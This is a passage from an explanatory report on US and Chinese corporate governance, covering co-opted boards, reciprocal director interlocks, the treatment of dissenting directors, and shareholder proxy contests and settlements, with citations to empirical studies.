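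The result, if right, is ironic because regulators wanted more independent directors to strengthen oversight, and the quickest way to get them was for boards to recruit them under sitting chief executives.

### What else co-option could be measuring

Co-option measures when a director joined, not who chose her. A director who joins after the chief executive takes office counts as co-opted whether the chief executive, a search firm or a hostile investor recommended her, yet Ferri and colleagues traced only about a fifth of disclosed recommendations to management. The measure can also understate a chief executive's influence. A chief executive promoted after ten years as second in command may have suggested several directors who count as non-co-opted because they joined before the promotion.

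If co-opted boards really are more lenient, the reason may be informal influence that the disclosures don't capture, or it may have nothing to do with how directors are selected. A director who joins when the others are already used to deferring to the chief executive may defer as well, whereas the directors who hired her have seen someone else run the company and know that someone else could do so again.

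Tenure could also explain these results, since co-option rises almost automatically with a chief executive's time in office, as does the chief executive's power in general. Coles and colleagues controlled for tenure, and also tested a measure of co-option with the part predicted by tenure removed. Their main results held. When they replaced co-option with tenure, tenure had no effect on pay, so it can't account for the pay result. But it did weaken the link between bad performance and dismissal, much as co-option does. In one stricter test, the effect of co-option on dismissal was similar in size but no longer statistically significant. The dismissal result is therefore hard to separate from the effect of tenure.

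A related explanation is that chief executives who do badly tend to leave early, before they have many new directors, so those with highly co-opted boards have mostly done well. Their boards are right to react less to a bad year. If a board judges a chief executive by her average annual result, a bad second year makes up half of her record, while a bad tenth year makes up a tenth. Even a board of tough directors would be slower to fire the veteran. Controlling for tenure removes some of this effect but doesn't account for how good each record was, which is why the test around the listing reforms matters so much.

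The researchers also considered whether inexperience explained the results, since a co-opted board has more newcomers, who may be slow to notice trouble. The results did not change when they allowed for the directors' average time on the board.

### Later findings, and the case for a friendly board

Hasan and Miah reviewed 30 articles on co-option from 2002 to 2023 and found reports of both harm and benefit. Companies with co-opted audit committees misstated their accounts more often, and co-opted boards were associated with higher pay and more manipulation of earnings. Other studies linked co-option to more spending on research and development, perhaps because a chief executive who feels safe can wait longer for results. The review covered only articles in ranked journals, nearly all of which had been cited, so it may miss studies that found no effect.

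Takeover defenses help protect chief executives' jobs, because a buyer usually replaces the top executives. Miah, Hasan and Mollah's *How Co-Opted Boards Lead to Anti-Takeover Provisions* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025) covers 5,585 company-years from 2012 to 2022 and reports that companies with co-opted boards had, on average, only 0.8% more defenses than other companies. The title describes co-opted boards as the cause, but a chief executive who fears a takeover has reason to want both friendly directors and strong defenses.

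Renée Adams and Daniel Ferreira's *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (2007) makes the most serious argument for co-option, which rests on the conflict between a board's advising and monitoring roles. Suppose a chief executive suspects that a new product has a major flaw. If she tells a tough board, she may get good advice on fixing it, but she also gives the directors a reason to take the decision away from her. She may prefer to say nothing and hope her engineers can solve it. She has less to lose by telling a friendly board. Shareholders can therefore be better off with directors who monitor less, if the advice is valuable enough to make up for the weaker monitoring.

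On this theory, co-opted boards give up some discipline in exchange for being better informed, so co-option should help most where advice matters most. Coles and colleagues mention preliminary evidence that at companies that depend heavily on specialized knowledge, market value relative to assets seemed to rise with co-option. They did not publish the details because they thought the analysis needed firmer foundations. Such a pattern would also fit Duchin and colleagues' finding that adding outsiders hurt companies that were hard to understand.

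The pay result is harder for the theory to explain, since a chief executive who can already confide in her board shouldn't also need a raise. Hermalin and Weisbach's bargaining model can explain it, because in that model a chief executive who is hard to replace can negotiate both a friendlier board and higher pay. To distinguish a chief executive's candor from a board's leniency, a researcher would need to know what chief executives told their boards, and when. Minutes and board papers contain some of this information, but companies rarely release them outside of lawsuits.

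## Shared board seats and social ties

An interlock is a connection between two companies through the people on their boards. Researchers can trace interlocks between listed US companies without seeing any minutes, because these companies must tell shareholders which other boards their directors sit on. Some interlocks give directors a reason to go easy on a chief executive, and others only let information pass between companies.

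Suppose Ana is the chief executive of company A and Ben is the chief executive of company B.

- Shared director: Carol sits on both boards (A – Carol – B).
- Reciprocal interlock: Ana sits on B's board, and Ben sits on A's (A ⇄ B).
- Indirect interlock, as Wikipedia's *Interlocking directorate* defines it: a director of A and a director of B both sit on the board of company C (A → C ← B).

Carol can tell B's board how A refinanced its debt, but she has no more reason to please Ana than any other director does. An indirect interlock is an even weaker link, because it depends on what two people happen to tell each other at C's meetings.

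Only the reciprocal interlock lets two chief executives reward or punish each other. If Ben votes on Ana's pay in March and she votes on his in May, he has a reason not to object to her bonus. They don't need to agree to this or even mention it. The threat of retaliation probably protects a chief executive's pay better than her job. If Ben persuades Ana's board to dismiss her, she may well lose her seat on his board too, but if he tries and fails, she will still be on his board and will hold a grudge.

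In *Executive Pay*, Godechot, Horton and Millo add two arrangements that are harder to spot. In a delayed exchange, Ben invites Ana to join his board after his term on hers has ended. In a three-company loop, Ana sits on B's board, Ben sits on C's, and C's chief executive sits on A's.

### What reciprocal seats did to pay

Hallock (1997), in *Reciprocally Interlocking Boards of Directors and Executive Compensation*, collected the names, jobs and employers of the people who held 9,804 board seats at the largest US companies in 1992. At 8% of the companies, the chief executive sat on the board of another company whose chief executive sat on the first company's board, which is called a reciprocal interlock. At 20%, the company and another company each had a current or retired employee, not necessarily the chief executive, on the other's board.

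Chief executives with reciprocal interlocks earned 46–52% more than others, depending on the measure of pay. But their companies were also more than twice as large. After Hallock controlled for size, industry, share returns, the number of directors and the chief executive's age and experience, the gap in salary and bonus fell to about 7%, and the gap in total pay almost disappeared. Neither remaining gap was statistically significant.

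The result depends on how a researcher controls for company size. Pay rises with a company's market value, but each extra dollar of value adds less than the one before. When Hallock instead assumed a linear relationship in the same data, the estimated effect of employee interlocks on salary and bonus nearly doubled and became statistically significant.

Some companies swap directors for ordinary commercial reasons, for example because one supplies the other. Hallock searched company filings and found a business relationship for 36% of the companies whose chief executives had swapped seats. When he counted these companies as not interlocked, the estimated premium in salary and bonus rose to 17%, the figure in his abstract. That estimate has a t-statistic of about 1.5, below the usual threshold of about 2 for statistical significance. The same change made the estimate for total pay slightly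 negative. Hallock's study is therefore weak evidence that reciprocal interlocks raised chief executives' pay.

He found a clearer gap in perks and other pay outside salary and bonus, such as insurance policies and club memberships. Among companies that gave any such pay, it was about 57% higher where employees had swapped board seats. This fits Bebchuk and Fried's idea of camouflage. However, the gap was only about 26% where the chief executives themselves had swapped seats, even though they had the most direct opportunity to help each other.

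### Why chief executives swap seats

To test whether interlocks could be coincidence, Hallock randomly reassigned the directors to seats 999 times. Real companies had about five times as many employee interlocks as the random assignments produced. This rules out chance but leaves several explanations, including that large companies all want directors who have run large companies.

Fich and White (2001), in *Why Do CEOs Reciprocally Sit on Each Other's Boards?*, looked for the conditions under which these interlocks form. They used Hallock's data on the same 9,804 seats but found reciprocal CEO interlocks at 87 of 610 companies, or 14.2%, compared with his 8%. The difference probably comes from definitions or from which companies they kept in the sample. The baseline could therefore be anywhere from 8% to 14%, even for one set of boards.

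The strongest result was that reciprocal interlocks were more likely at companies whose directors held many other board seats. They were less likely where stock options made up more of the chief executive's pay and where the board met more often. Fich and White (2005) concluded in the published version that the interlocks mainly benefit the chief executives, not their shareholders.

The options result supports this conclusion if chief executives with more to gain at their own company spend less time on outside seats. But a chief executive who owns a lot of the company's stock also has more to gain there, and ownership made no significant difference once Fich and White allowed for other factors. The result for meetings has several possible explanations, since frequent meetings may mean a vigilant board, a busy chief executive or a company in trouble that other chief executives prefer to avoid.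 Fich and White also found that companies with reciprocal interlocks had *higher* market values relative to their assets, though chief executives of successful companies may simply get more invitations to join boards.

Evidence on later performance is mixed. A study of 1,731 chief executives who joined other companies' boards, summarized in strategy+business, found that they had no effect on performance, except a negative one when two chief executives sat on each other's boards. Godechot and colleagues found no consistent effect on performance.

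### A rule change as a test

Godechot and colleagues used a better test of whether interlocks raise pay. They followed executives at 3,395 US companies between 1990 and 2015 and compared each executive's pay before and after the company entered or left an interlock. This controls for anything about the person or the company that doesn't change, such as a talent for negotiation.

They also used the exchange rules that took effect around 2004, which kept chief executives with reciprocal interlocks off each other's pay committees but let them stay on the boards. If companies paid more because an interlock brought them useful information, the premium should have lasted, because the executives still sat on each other's boards. If the premium was a favor, it should have shrunk once the executives lost their direct say over each other's pay.

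Before 2004, entering a reciprocal interlock raised bonuses by about 22% and total cash pay by about 6%. Afterwards the premium disappeared, and executives at companies with reciprocal interlocks earned less than others. Three-company loops, which the new rules didn't cover, still raised bonuses and cash pay.

This is the best evidence that reciprocal seats worked through favors. *Executive Compensation, Interlocked Compensation Committees, and the 162(M) Cap on Tax Deductibility* reports a similar pattern after a tax rule led some executives to drop their interlocks, when their salaries fell significantly. (The same rule limited how much pay a company could deduct, which was a reason to cut salaries anyway.)

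The 2004 test has weaknesses. Other governance reforms arrived at the same time, and companies that kept reciprocal interlocks despite the criticism may have been unusual, perhaps because they had a strong business reason or were especially careful about pay. The result for three-company loops also depends on very few cases, since only about 0.3% of companies were in a loop of three or four in an average year.

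### How common they are now

Godechot and colleagues found that in an average year, 1.4% of companies had a reciprocal interlock. Hallock's 8% isn't comparable, because he studied only the largest companies. When Godechot and colleagues also counted delayed exchanges and longer loops, the number of companies involved peaked at the end of the 1990s, at 101 of 2,769, and these arrangements were "almost non-existent after 2013". Stricter governance codes discouraged them, and companies also stopped giving board seats to executives below the chief executive, which left fewer people to swap.

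They are probably still rare in the 2020s, since active chief executives now join fewer boards. These executives made up 12% of new independent directors at S&P 500 companies in 2025, down from 17% in 2015, according to the *2025 S&P 500 New Director Snapshot* (2025) from Spencer Stuart, a firm that recruits directors.

Simple interlocks, in which two companies share a director, are much more common. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Interlocking Directorates, Competition, and Innovation* (2025) reports that nearly 85% of S&P 1500 companies shared a director with another company in the index in the early 2010s. Shi's *Shared Directors, Shared Decisions* (2025) found a shared director in 57.8% of company-quarters between 1994 and 2023, using a wider set of listed companies. An outsider who treated every interlock as a warning sign would therefore flag most large companies.

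### What the law reaches

Section 8 of the Clayton Act, a US antitrust law from 1914, bars anyone from being a director or officer of two competing corporations above a certain size. The government doesn't have to prove that the shared seat harmed competition, as a federal court held in a 1953 case against Sears, Roebuck.

Congress wrote Section 8 of the Clayton Act to stop rivals from coordinating, so its ban misses most of the interlocks that matter for executive influence. Suppose Ana is an officer of company A and a director of company B, and Ben is an officer of B. If the companies compete, Ana breaks the law even if Ben never joins A's board. If A makes software and B runs hospitals, Ana and Ben can sit on each other's boards and vote on each other's pay without violating Section 8.

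The exchanges' rule on pay committees comes closer to addressing the problem, but two chief executives can still sit on each other's *nominating* committees and count as independent if their boards find no other material relationship.

Shared directors are not unusual, even between competitors. In *Anticompetitive Directors*, Miles, Lemley and Van Loo (2025) studied private and public companies and found 2,309 cases of one person sitting on the boards of two direct competitors. Among companies with data on at least five board members, 8.1% had such an interlock. A court might disagree with some of their judgments about which companies compete, but Section 8 of the Clayton Act had evidently not deterred many of these directors. One reason may be that the director usually just has to give up one of the seats.

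According to Wikipedia, lawyers have long described Section 8 as unenforced. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law alongside the Justice Department, has since acted against interlocks. In August 2023 it sued over one and settled the same day, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog. The case involved an entity that was not a corporation, so the FTC was applying the ban on interlocks more broadly than Section 8, which refers to corporations.

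### Friends who pass every test

A chief executive's close friends can meet every stock exchange test of director independence, as Musk's apparently did at Tesla. Such directors are formally but not socially independent.

According to Godechot and colleagues, Byoung-Hyoun Hwang and Seoyoung Kim found in *It Pays to Have Friends* (2009) that boards paid chief executives more when directors had social ties to them. Rayna Brown and others found much the same in a 2012 study that counted the social and professional ties chief executives had formed throughout their lives.

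But a correlation with pay can't show why these boards pay more. A director may be generous to a friend. He may also have similar views on pay to a chief executive who shares his background, and would then be just as generous to a stranger with those views. And a chief executive who knows many influential people may be worth more to the company.

Social ties are also harder to measure than shared seats. Researchers can look up where two people studied or worked, but many classmates never meet, and close friends may have no institution in common. The evidence about Musk's vacations with his directors came out in a lawsuit, and no database would have contained it.

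### Information or favor

Several studies suggest that the connections of chief executives and directors help their companies. Godechot and colleagues cite one by Joseph Engelberg and others (2013), which found that a chief executive's outside connections, such as former colleagues and classmates, bring the company valuable information and that companies pay chief executives for them. These contacts don't set the chief executive's pay, so they can't return a favor by raising it. Another study, by Joanne Horton and others (2012), found that companies whose directors were more central in the network of boards paid those directors more and performed better afterwards.

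Shi shows that decisions spread between companies through ordinary shared directors. Bill Campbell sat on the boards of both Apple and Intuit, a software company. Intuit paid its first dividend in late 2011, and Apple resumed dividends a few quarters later after 17 years without one. A single case could be coincidence, and two companies with similar needs might choose both the same director and the same dividend policy.

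To get around this, Shi used the age limits that many boards set for their members. When a shared director reaches 72, the connection often ends for a reason unrelated to either company's plans. While the connection lasted, a company was more likely to copy the other's large dividend increases, by an estimated 1.01%, and its first dividends, by 0.27%. These small effects were stronger for directors with long tenure and few other seats, and weaker when the shared director was a senior executive.

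The weaker effect for executives undermines one defense of reciprocal interlocks, that chief executives sit on each other's boards to learn from each other. Copying also isn't always good for the company. After a company copied another's decision, its shares generally did well if investors had welcomed the decision at the first company and badly if they had disliked it.

Applying Shi's method to directors who are friends of the chief executive could help separate favor from information. Suppose 200 companies each lose a director to an age limit, and in 100 of them the director was the chief executive's friend. A retired friend can still advise her, but he can no longer vote on her pay or job. If his presence on the board was a favor to her, her pay should fall relative to pay at the other 100 companies, and the board should become quicker to dismiss her after bad results. If he mainly brought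 the company information, neither should change much, and any loss should appear in the company's performance.

The other 100 companies are needed for comparison because every retirement removes an experienced director, whether or not he is the chief executive's friend. The two groups of directors would also need similar tenure, since long-serving directors have more influence. The test would still miss some favors, because the chief executive may help choose her friend's replacement.

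## What happens to directors who dissent

A chief executive with no say over new directors can still end up with a friendly board if directors who oppose her lose their seats and the others notice. Dissent is a director's recorded vote, statement or resignation against management's position. It is rare wherever researchers have counted it. That rarity is hard to interpret because directors stay quiet both when they are satisfied and when they are afraid.

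### Why directors wait for each other

Warther (1998), in *Board effectiveness and board dissent*, modeled a board whose members risk their seats by opposing management. The reasoning runs as follows:

1. Each outside director forms a private opinion of the chief executive from incomplete information.
2. The board votes on whether to keep her.
3. If a majority votes against her, she goes, and the directors who opposed her are safe.
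4. If the vote fails, she stays, and the directors who opposed her lose their seats.

Suppose a board consists of the chief executive and two outsiders, who can remove her only if both vote against her. Each outsider owns shares that would gain $50,000 under a better chief executive, and each expects $450,000 in future fees if he keeps his seat. A director who votes against her gains $50,000 if his colleague does the same and loses the $450,000 in fees if his colleague doesn't. On average, he comes out ahead only if he is more than 90% sure that his colleague will vote against her too.

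Both outsiders may therefore think the chief executive is doing badly and still vote to keep her. When the company misses a debt payment, each can be almost certain that the other agrees, and they remove her together. Someone reading the minutes would find years of unanimous support and then a sudden dismissal, much like Mace's account of boards that act in a crisis. The board has some influence even before the crisis, because the chief executive knows the outsiders could act if things got bad enough and has a reason to prevent that.

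How sure each outsider must be that the other will also dissent depends on what the seat is worth. If they expected only $50,000 in future fees, each would need to be just 50% sure, so generous pay can make directors less likely to dissent. Talking privately before the vote would help, but the director who starts the conversation takes a similar risk, because his colleague might repeat it to the chief executive.

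### What American companies disclose

American companies don't have to publish how individual directors voted. Outsiders are most likely to learn of a dispute from Form 8-K, the notice a company files with the SEC after a major event. If a director resigns over a disagreement with the company's operations, policies or practices, the company has four business days to file a brief description of the circumstances. It must also give the director a copy, and if the director replies with a letter, the company must file that too, within two business days.

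Before August 2004, a company had to report a dispute with a departing director only if the director wrote a letter about it and asked for publication. Since then, the company has had to report the dispute if one of its officers knows it was why the director left.

Agrawal and Chen (2017), in *Boardroom brawls*, studied disputes that became public. According to Gerdes's *Boardroom Brawls*, a University of Alabama article about a draft of the study, they found about 1,100 resignations with letters from 1994 to 2006 and traced 181 of them to a dispute. Share prices fell significantly on the news. The companies had been performing poorly and were more likely to lose their stock exchange listing within a year. Recently appointed directors, entrepreneurs, venture capitalists and investment bankers were more likely to be involved in a dispute. Agrawal thought strong personalities were probably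 part of the reason. Warther's model would also predict more dissent from people with good careers elsewhere, because they have less to lose.

Public disputes are much rarer at the largest companies. Eckstein and Granov (2024), in *The Sound of Silence in Corporate Director Resignations*, reviewed 54,404 filings by S&P 500 companies from 2016 to 2024 and found 3,825 resignations of directors and senior executives. Companies attributed four of them (0.1%) to a disagreement. The rate for directors alone would be somewhat higher, because the rule on disagreements doesn't cover executives. The sample also includes only companies still in the index, so it leaves out some of those that got into the worst trouble.

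Some of the other departures did involve disagreements. Peter Thiel left Meta's board in 2022, and the company's filing mentioned no dispute. News reports later said he was frustrated with the company's spending on the metaverse and had raised the matter at a board meeting. In the few cases where companies admitted to a conflict, the public often already knew about it.

Companies have reasons to say little, including lawsuits and the fall in the share price. Eckstein and Granov argue that directors also have reasons to stay quiet, because those who resign in protest become known as troublemakers and are effectively blacklisted. But four cases are too few to test this. Dewally and Peck (2010), in *Upheaval in the Boardroom*, found that outside directors who leave quietly tend to be retirees in their mid-sixties who work as professional directors. They may depend on other boards for their income,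 or may be ready to stop serving.

Directors who resign can also be sued. In *Puda Coal* (2013), three independent directors accused the chairman of taking the company's main assets, then resigned and left him as the only director. Leo Strine, the judge in the *Oracle* case, refused to dismiss a claim that they had breached their duties by resigning. In *Rich v. Chong*, the same year, Fuqi's shareholders sued its directors for failing to maintain adequate internal controls. Directors had resigned in protest over the mishandling of an audit committee investigation, but another Delaware judge let the suit go ahead. Neither ruling found the directors liable. A director who left quietly could face either claim too, but a letter explaining the resignation would help shareholders prove that the director knew about the trouble.

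Even a director's silent exit can be a bad sign. Fahlenbrach, Low and Stulz (2015) studied companies whose independent directors left unexpectedly. These companies afterwards had worse returns, corrected their accounts more often and faced more shareholder lawsuits. To check whether the departures themselves caused the trouble, the researchers also looked at directors who died in office. According to CFA Institute (2017), which trains investment analysts, the results suggest directors leave because they expect bad news. If so, some directors left when they could have warned others.

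### What Chinese companies disclose

Since 2004, Chinese listed companies have had to disclose which independent directors dissented, on which proposal, and what they said. *Reputation Concerns of Independent Directors* (Jiang, Wan and Zhao, 2016) covers 859 proposals from 2004 to 2012 on which at least one independent director voted against or abstained. Its main test compares directors who voted on the same proposal, so differences between companies or proposals can't explain the results.

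The dissenters rarely got their way, since 92% of the proposals passed, but their dissent alerted investors, banks and the regulator. Share prices fell by an average of 2.0–2.6% over the 21 days around the announcement, the companies got fewer new bank loans, and the regulator almost always opened an investigation.

A Chinese independent director can serve at most two three-year terms at one company. Directors in their first term, who could still hope for reappointment, were about five percentage points less likely to dissent than those in their second. Experience did not explain the gap. Directors with a social tie to the chairman, chief executive or owner, such as a shared employer or birthplace, were also less likely to dissent. Directors who ran other companies dissented less often too, while lawyers and accountants dissented more often.

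Directors who dissented were less likely to stay on the board of the company where they did so. Of these directors, 10.7% left before their term ended, compared with 7.1% of the others, and companies reappointed 44.6% of dissenters, compared with 55.6% of the rest. Dissenters didn't seem to be giving up directorships in general, because they lost seats at other companies at almost the same rate as their colleagues.

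But over the next three years, dissenters gained an average of 0.15 more new board seats at other companies than colleagues who had sat on the same board. When the regulator punished a company, it also penalized about 44% of the independent directors, and the researchers estimate that dissent cut that risk to about 31%.

For a director who wants to keep his seat, dissent brings roughly equal gains and losses in board seats. His chance of reappointment is 11 percentage points lower, an average loss of 0.11 of a seat, and he gains an average of 0.15 of a seat elsewhere. The comparison is rough because the two figures cover different groups of directors. Both the early departures and the new seats were concentrated among people with no press coverage or no other directorships, so well-known directors had little to lose or gain.

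The departure result is the weaker one. The researchers' comparison of directors on the same board covered only 53 boards, and the effect was borderline statistically significant. The evidence for seat gains is stronger, but companies may have wanted these directors for qualities that also made them speak up. The researchers controlled for education and press coverage, but not for traits such as diligence.

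Only 5.9% of independent directors dissented even once in these years, so pushing them out can't have changed most boards much. If the dissenters' losses matter, it is mainly because the other 94% of independent directors know about them.

### Why the two countries differ

Warther's assumption about what happens to a dissenter's own seat holds up reasonably well in China. The disagreement is over dissenters' careers elsewhere, since Chinese dissenters gained seats on other boards and American ones supposedly can't get any.

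Some of this comes from what researchers can observe. In China, they can see cases where a director votes no and stays on the board. In American filings, a dispute appears only after the director has left, so the cases are mostly those in which the relationship had broken down completely. An American director who objected, won the argument and stayed would not be in the data.

Executives of other companies make up about half of independent directors in the United States but only 14% in China, where professors and former officials are more common. An American dissenter's next nomination may therefore depend on people who run companies themselves and can imagine him opposing them. Insiders still have influence in China, however, because management or large shareholders usually nominate the independent directors there too.

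Chinese regulators punish independent directors often enough that a recorded objection is useful protection. The SEC rarely pursues outside directors, so staying silent is less risky for an American director.

### Does the market reward good monitors?

Fama argued that the market for directors disciplines them, and Hermalin and Weisbach replied that this depends on whether shareholders or chief executives choose directors. Dissenting votes are a poor test of this in the United States because shareholders can't see them, but other things directors do are public.

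A poison pill is a plan that lets a company's other shareholders buy stock cheaply once a hostile bidder's stake passes a set level, which makes a takeover too expensive. It protects the chief executive's job, and the board adopts it openly. Johnson, Karpoff and Wittry (2024), in *The Consequences to Directors for Deploying Poison Pills*, compared directors within the same company and found that non-executive directors who adopted pills got fewer shareholder votes, lost more seats across all their boards, and were less likely to win new ones. This is good evidence for Fama, because the directors were also penalized at other companies, whose chief executives had no quarrel with them.

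Shareholders' opposition has consequences as well, even though American director elections rarely remove anyone. In *The Power of Shareholder Votes*, Aggarwal, Dahiya and Prabhala (2015) found that directors who drew many votes against them were more likely to leave the board, and that those who stayed moved to less prominent positions. Directors who chaired important committees were less likely to be forced out, even though they have the most influence.

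Directors don't always get credit for dismissing a chief executive, even though it should be the clearest case of good monitoring. According to Jiang and colleagues, earlier research had found that directors who removed failing chief executives gained opportunities. But von Meyerinck, Romer and Schmid (2021), in *CEO Turnover and Director Reputation*, found that outside directors connected to a forced dismissal faced large and lasting increases in withheld votes when they stood for re-election. The increase occurred only in some cases, including dismissals for poor performance and those with no successor ready. Shareholders may have blamed the directors for letting things get that far.

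The labor market does punish directors for some visible failures, but that is only half of Fama's claim. Whether it also rewards a director who stops a bad plan depends on whether outsiders hear about it. Shareholders usually don't know who objected, though fellow directors and the chief executive always do. Jiang and colleagues cite Kaplan and Reishus's (1990) argument that boards keep directors largely for their loyalty but recruit new ones largely for their reputation. That would explain why Chinese dissenters fared worse at one company and better at others, and it suggests that public votes strengthen the incentive to monitor.

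### What a unanimous record can mean

Directors dissented at about 0.6% of board meetings in a Chinese sample and disagreed with the chief executive at about 2% in an Israeli one. Many proposals are routine, but simple agreement is still unlikely to produce so little dissent. A typical company in the Chinese sample had three independent directors and voted on about 27 proposals a year. If each director independently disagreed with 5% of proposals, fewer than 2% of companies would get through a year without a dissenting vote, but about 97% did. For that to reflect the directors' real opinions, each would have to disagree with only about one proposal in 2,700, or one in 900 if the three always thought alike.

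Some disagreement must therefore end before the vote, either because directors persuade management to change or drop a proposal or because they keep their objections to themselves. The Chinese data contain signs of both. Among directors voting on the same proposal, those in their first term were less likely to dissent, which suggests fear. Across different boards, however, first-term directors were no less likely to dissent, and if anything slightly more so. Jiang and colleagues suggest that managers avoid putting forward dubious proposals when many directors are ready to object, which would mean that a lack of dissenting votes can be a sign of a tough board.

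Better data could tell these explanations apart:

| | Directors' sealed opinions before the meeting | Successive drafts of the proposal | Votes of directors with no reappointment to lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Match the votes | Change little | Same as everyone else's |
| Earlier bargaining | Critical of the first draft, favorable to the last | Change in the way directors asked | Same as everyone else's |
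| Fear | Critical of proposals the directors then approve | Change little | More often against |

Outsiders seldom see the opinions or the drafts. *Tornetta* was an exception, because McCormick could see from the emails and drafts how little the directors had bargained before their unanimous vote. A vote against management doesn't prove independence either. In *Marchand*, Rankin had cast such a vote, and the court still had doubts about his independence.

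The easiest votes to collect are those of directors about to reach an age limit, who can't be reappointed however they vote. American boards could publish these votes. If these directors objected more in their last year than in earlier years, and more than colleagues with several years left, fear of losing their seats would explain some of their earlier silence. The comparison wouldn't detect fear among directors who hope for seats on other boards, and it would leave out directors who had already left.

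## How shareholders can put up their own candidates

As long as the company's slate is the only one, a director who wants to keep his seat has little reason to risk annoying the chief executive. Shareholders can change that by nominating their own candidates, or by convincing the board that they will.

### A contest from notice to vote

In a full proxy contest, a shareholder nominates candidates, writes a proxy statement and asks other shareholders to vote for them. The challenger pays for lawyers, mailings and a firm that contacts shareholders, and usually recovers the money only by winning, while the company pays for the board's defense.

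Engine No. 1, a new investment firm, ran the best-known recent contest in 2021, against the oil company ExxonMobil. It owned about $40 million of Exxon's shares, or 0.02% of the company. In December 2020 it wrote to the board and named four candidates, and it formally nominated them in January. It criticized Exxon's spending, its lack of a plan for a world that uses less oil, and the fact that none of its outside directors had worked in the energy industry.

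Exxon responded by announcing a low-carbon business and adding three directors in February and March. ISS, which advises shareholders on how to vote, backed three of Engine No. 1's four candidates. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, the largest managers of index funds, each backed at least two. At the May 26 vote, 16 people ran for 12 seats, and the 12 with the most votes won, including three of Engine No. 1's candidates. The chief executive kept his seat, but one of the three directors Exxon had added lost his.

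Engine No. 1 expected to spend about $30 million on its campaign for seats on Exxon's board, and Exxon expected to spend about $35 million more than in a normal year. Exxon's shares would have had to rise by 75% for a $40 million holding to earn back the $30 million, so hardly any shareholder would run such a campaign for the gain on its shares alone. Engine No. 1 launched an index fund a month later and presumably benefited from the publicity.

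### One ballot for both sides

In 2021, Exxon's proxy card listed only Exxon's candidates, and Engine No. 1's card listed its own four plus Exxon candidates it had picked. A shareholder voting by proxy had to use one card or the other. Since September 2022, the SEC's Rule 14a-19 has required both sides to use a universal proxy card, which lists everyone. Stradley Ronon (2021), Paul, Weiss' *SEC Mandates Universal Proxies* and Haynes Boone's *SEC Introduces Universal Proxy Rule* describe the main steps:

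1. At least 60 days before the anniversary of the last annual meeting, the challenger tells the company whom it is nominating.
2. At least 50 days before the anniversary, the company tells the challenger whom it is nominating.
3. The challenger files its proxy statement at least 25 days before the meeting, or five days after the company files, if that is later.
4. The challenger asks for votes from holders of at least 67% of the voting power.

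The SEC added the 67% requirement because companies feared frivolous contests, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Universal Proxy Cards and the 67 Percent Solution* (2022). But a challenger can meet it by mailing shareholders a notice that directs them to a website, and the challenger doesn't need to own a minimum number of shares. SEC commissioner Hester Peirce voted against the rule partly for these reasons and called the threshold "easy to meet or ignore", according to Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *SEC Approves Universal Proxy Cards*.

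### Proxy access

Proxy access lets shareholders put a candidate on the company's proxy card without running a campaign. The SEC adopted a national rule in 2010, but a federal appeals court struck it down in 2011 because the SEC had not properly weighed its costs. Shareholders then asked individual companies for access, and most large companies now have a bylaw that grants it. The usual version lets a group of up to 20 shareholders who have together held 3% of the company for three years nominate up to 20% of the board.

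At a company worth $50 billion, a 3% stake is worth $1.5 billion, and activist hedge funds seldom hold that much for three years. Index funds and pension funds do, but they rarely want to propose directors. Shareholders have therefore tried to use proxy access only a handful of times. In 2016 the investment firm GAMCO used it to nominate a director at National Fuel Gas, a utility that GAMCO had earlier pushed to break up. The company rejected the nomination, saying GAMCO wanted to influence control of the company, which the bylaw did not allow. GAMCO then withdrew the nomination.

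The universal card has made proxy access even less useful, because a challenger with a single share can now get its nominees on the company's card. But a shareholder who nominates through an access bylaw does not have to solicit 67% of the votes, as other challengers do.

### Campaigns against a director

A shareholder with no candidate can urge others to withhold their votes from a sitting director, sometimes with only a public letter. In January 2026 John Gottwald, who held 19.6% of the manufacturer Tredegar, published a letter calling for the company to sell its businesses, and two directors then got only 32% and 35% support, according to Boardroom Alpha's *2026 Proxy Season Scorecard* (2026). The board can keep the directors after such a vote, as most boards did in 2026, and it chooses any replacement itself.

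### Most seats now come from settlements

A settlement usually starts with a nomination or the threat of one. The board offers the investor a seat or two, and in return the investor agrees not to run a contest or criticize the company, typically for about a year. Crozier, Wolf and Kovacs (2026), in *2026 Proxy Season Trends*, describe a case that never became a public fight. Garden Investments privately nominated directors at Fortune Brands, a maker of household products, and asked for a new plan for choosing the next chief executive. The company soon backtracked on the candidate it had announced for the job and put a Garden employee on its board.

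Governance Intelligence's *US activists overwhelmingly opted for settlements in 2026 proxy season, research shows* (2026) reports, using figures from the data firm Diligent, that activists won 85 US board seats in the first half of 2026, 84 of them by settlement. Only 12 proxy contests advanced, a third fewer than in the first half of 2025 (which implies about 18) and 64% fewer than in the first half of 2022 (about 33). Settlements took an average of 36 days to negotiate, up from 16.6.

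Saffari (2026), in *2026 Proxy Season Review*, counted 98 campaigns that ended in 2026, six of which went to a vote. Activists gained 58 board seats, 57 by settlement and one by a vote at Ingles Markets, a grocery chain.

Counts of campaigns differ more. *2026 Proxy Season Review* (Marchis-Mouren and Lapore, 2026) found that campaigns at Russell 3000 companies had fallen by nearly 75% since 2024, whereas Saffari's firm counted 104 at companies worth over $250 million, up from 88 a year earlier. The two counts cover different companies and probably define a campaign differently. Activists won a record number of seats in the 2025 season, according to Diligent's *The Proxy Season Review 2025* (2025).

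A settlement weakens the chief executive's influence over the choice of directors, but it doesn't give that choice to shareholders in general. The board and one investor negotiate it, and the other shareholders first vote on the new director at the next election, probably as part of an uncontested slate. The board can also insist on someone acceptable to both sides, and the chief executive may influence who that is.

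### Has the universal card changed who wins?

Axios' *Activists' Pyrrhic victory on proxy voting rules* (2024) reported that the share of seats activists won dropped steadily after the universal proxy card arrived, though many people had expected the card to help challengers. Saffari thinks the card has made it easier to win a single seat but nearly impossible to win a board majority, because shareholders can now replace the weakest director without accepting the challenger's whole slate.

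The share of contests that activists win is a poor measure of how the new rules affect their ability to get seats, because boards choose which contests to settle. Suppose that under the old rules ten companies faced contests and activists won seats at five. Under the new rules, the four boards most likely to lose settle by giving activists seats, and activists win at one of the other six. Their success rate at the ballot falls from 50% to 17%, although they still get seats at five companies.

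Challengers are selective too. Brav, Jiang and colleagues found that they were more likely to start a contest, and to take it to a vote, when they could expect shareholders to support them. Comparing success rates before and after the card was introduced therefore can't separate its effect from that of these choices. It is clearer that uncertainty about how shareholders will use the card has encouraged settlements. Crozier and colleagues, who advise companies on such votes, give it as a main reason for settling.

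### How boards defend themselves

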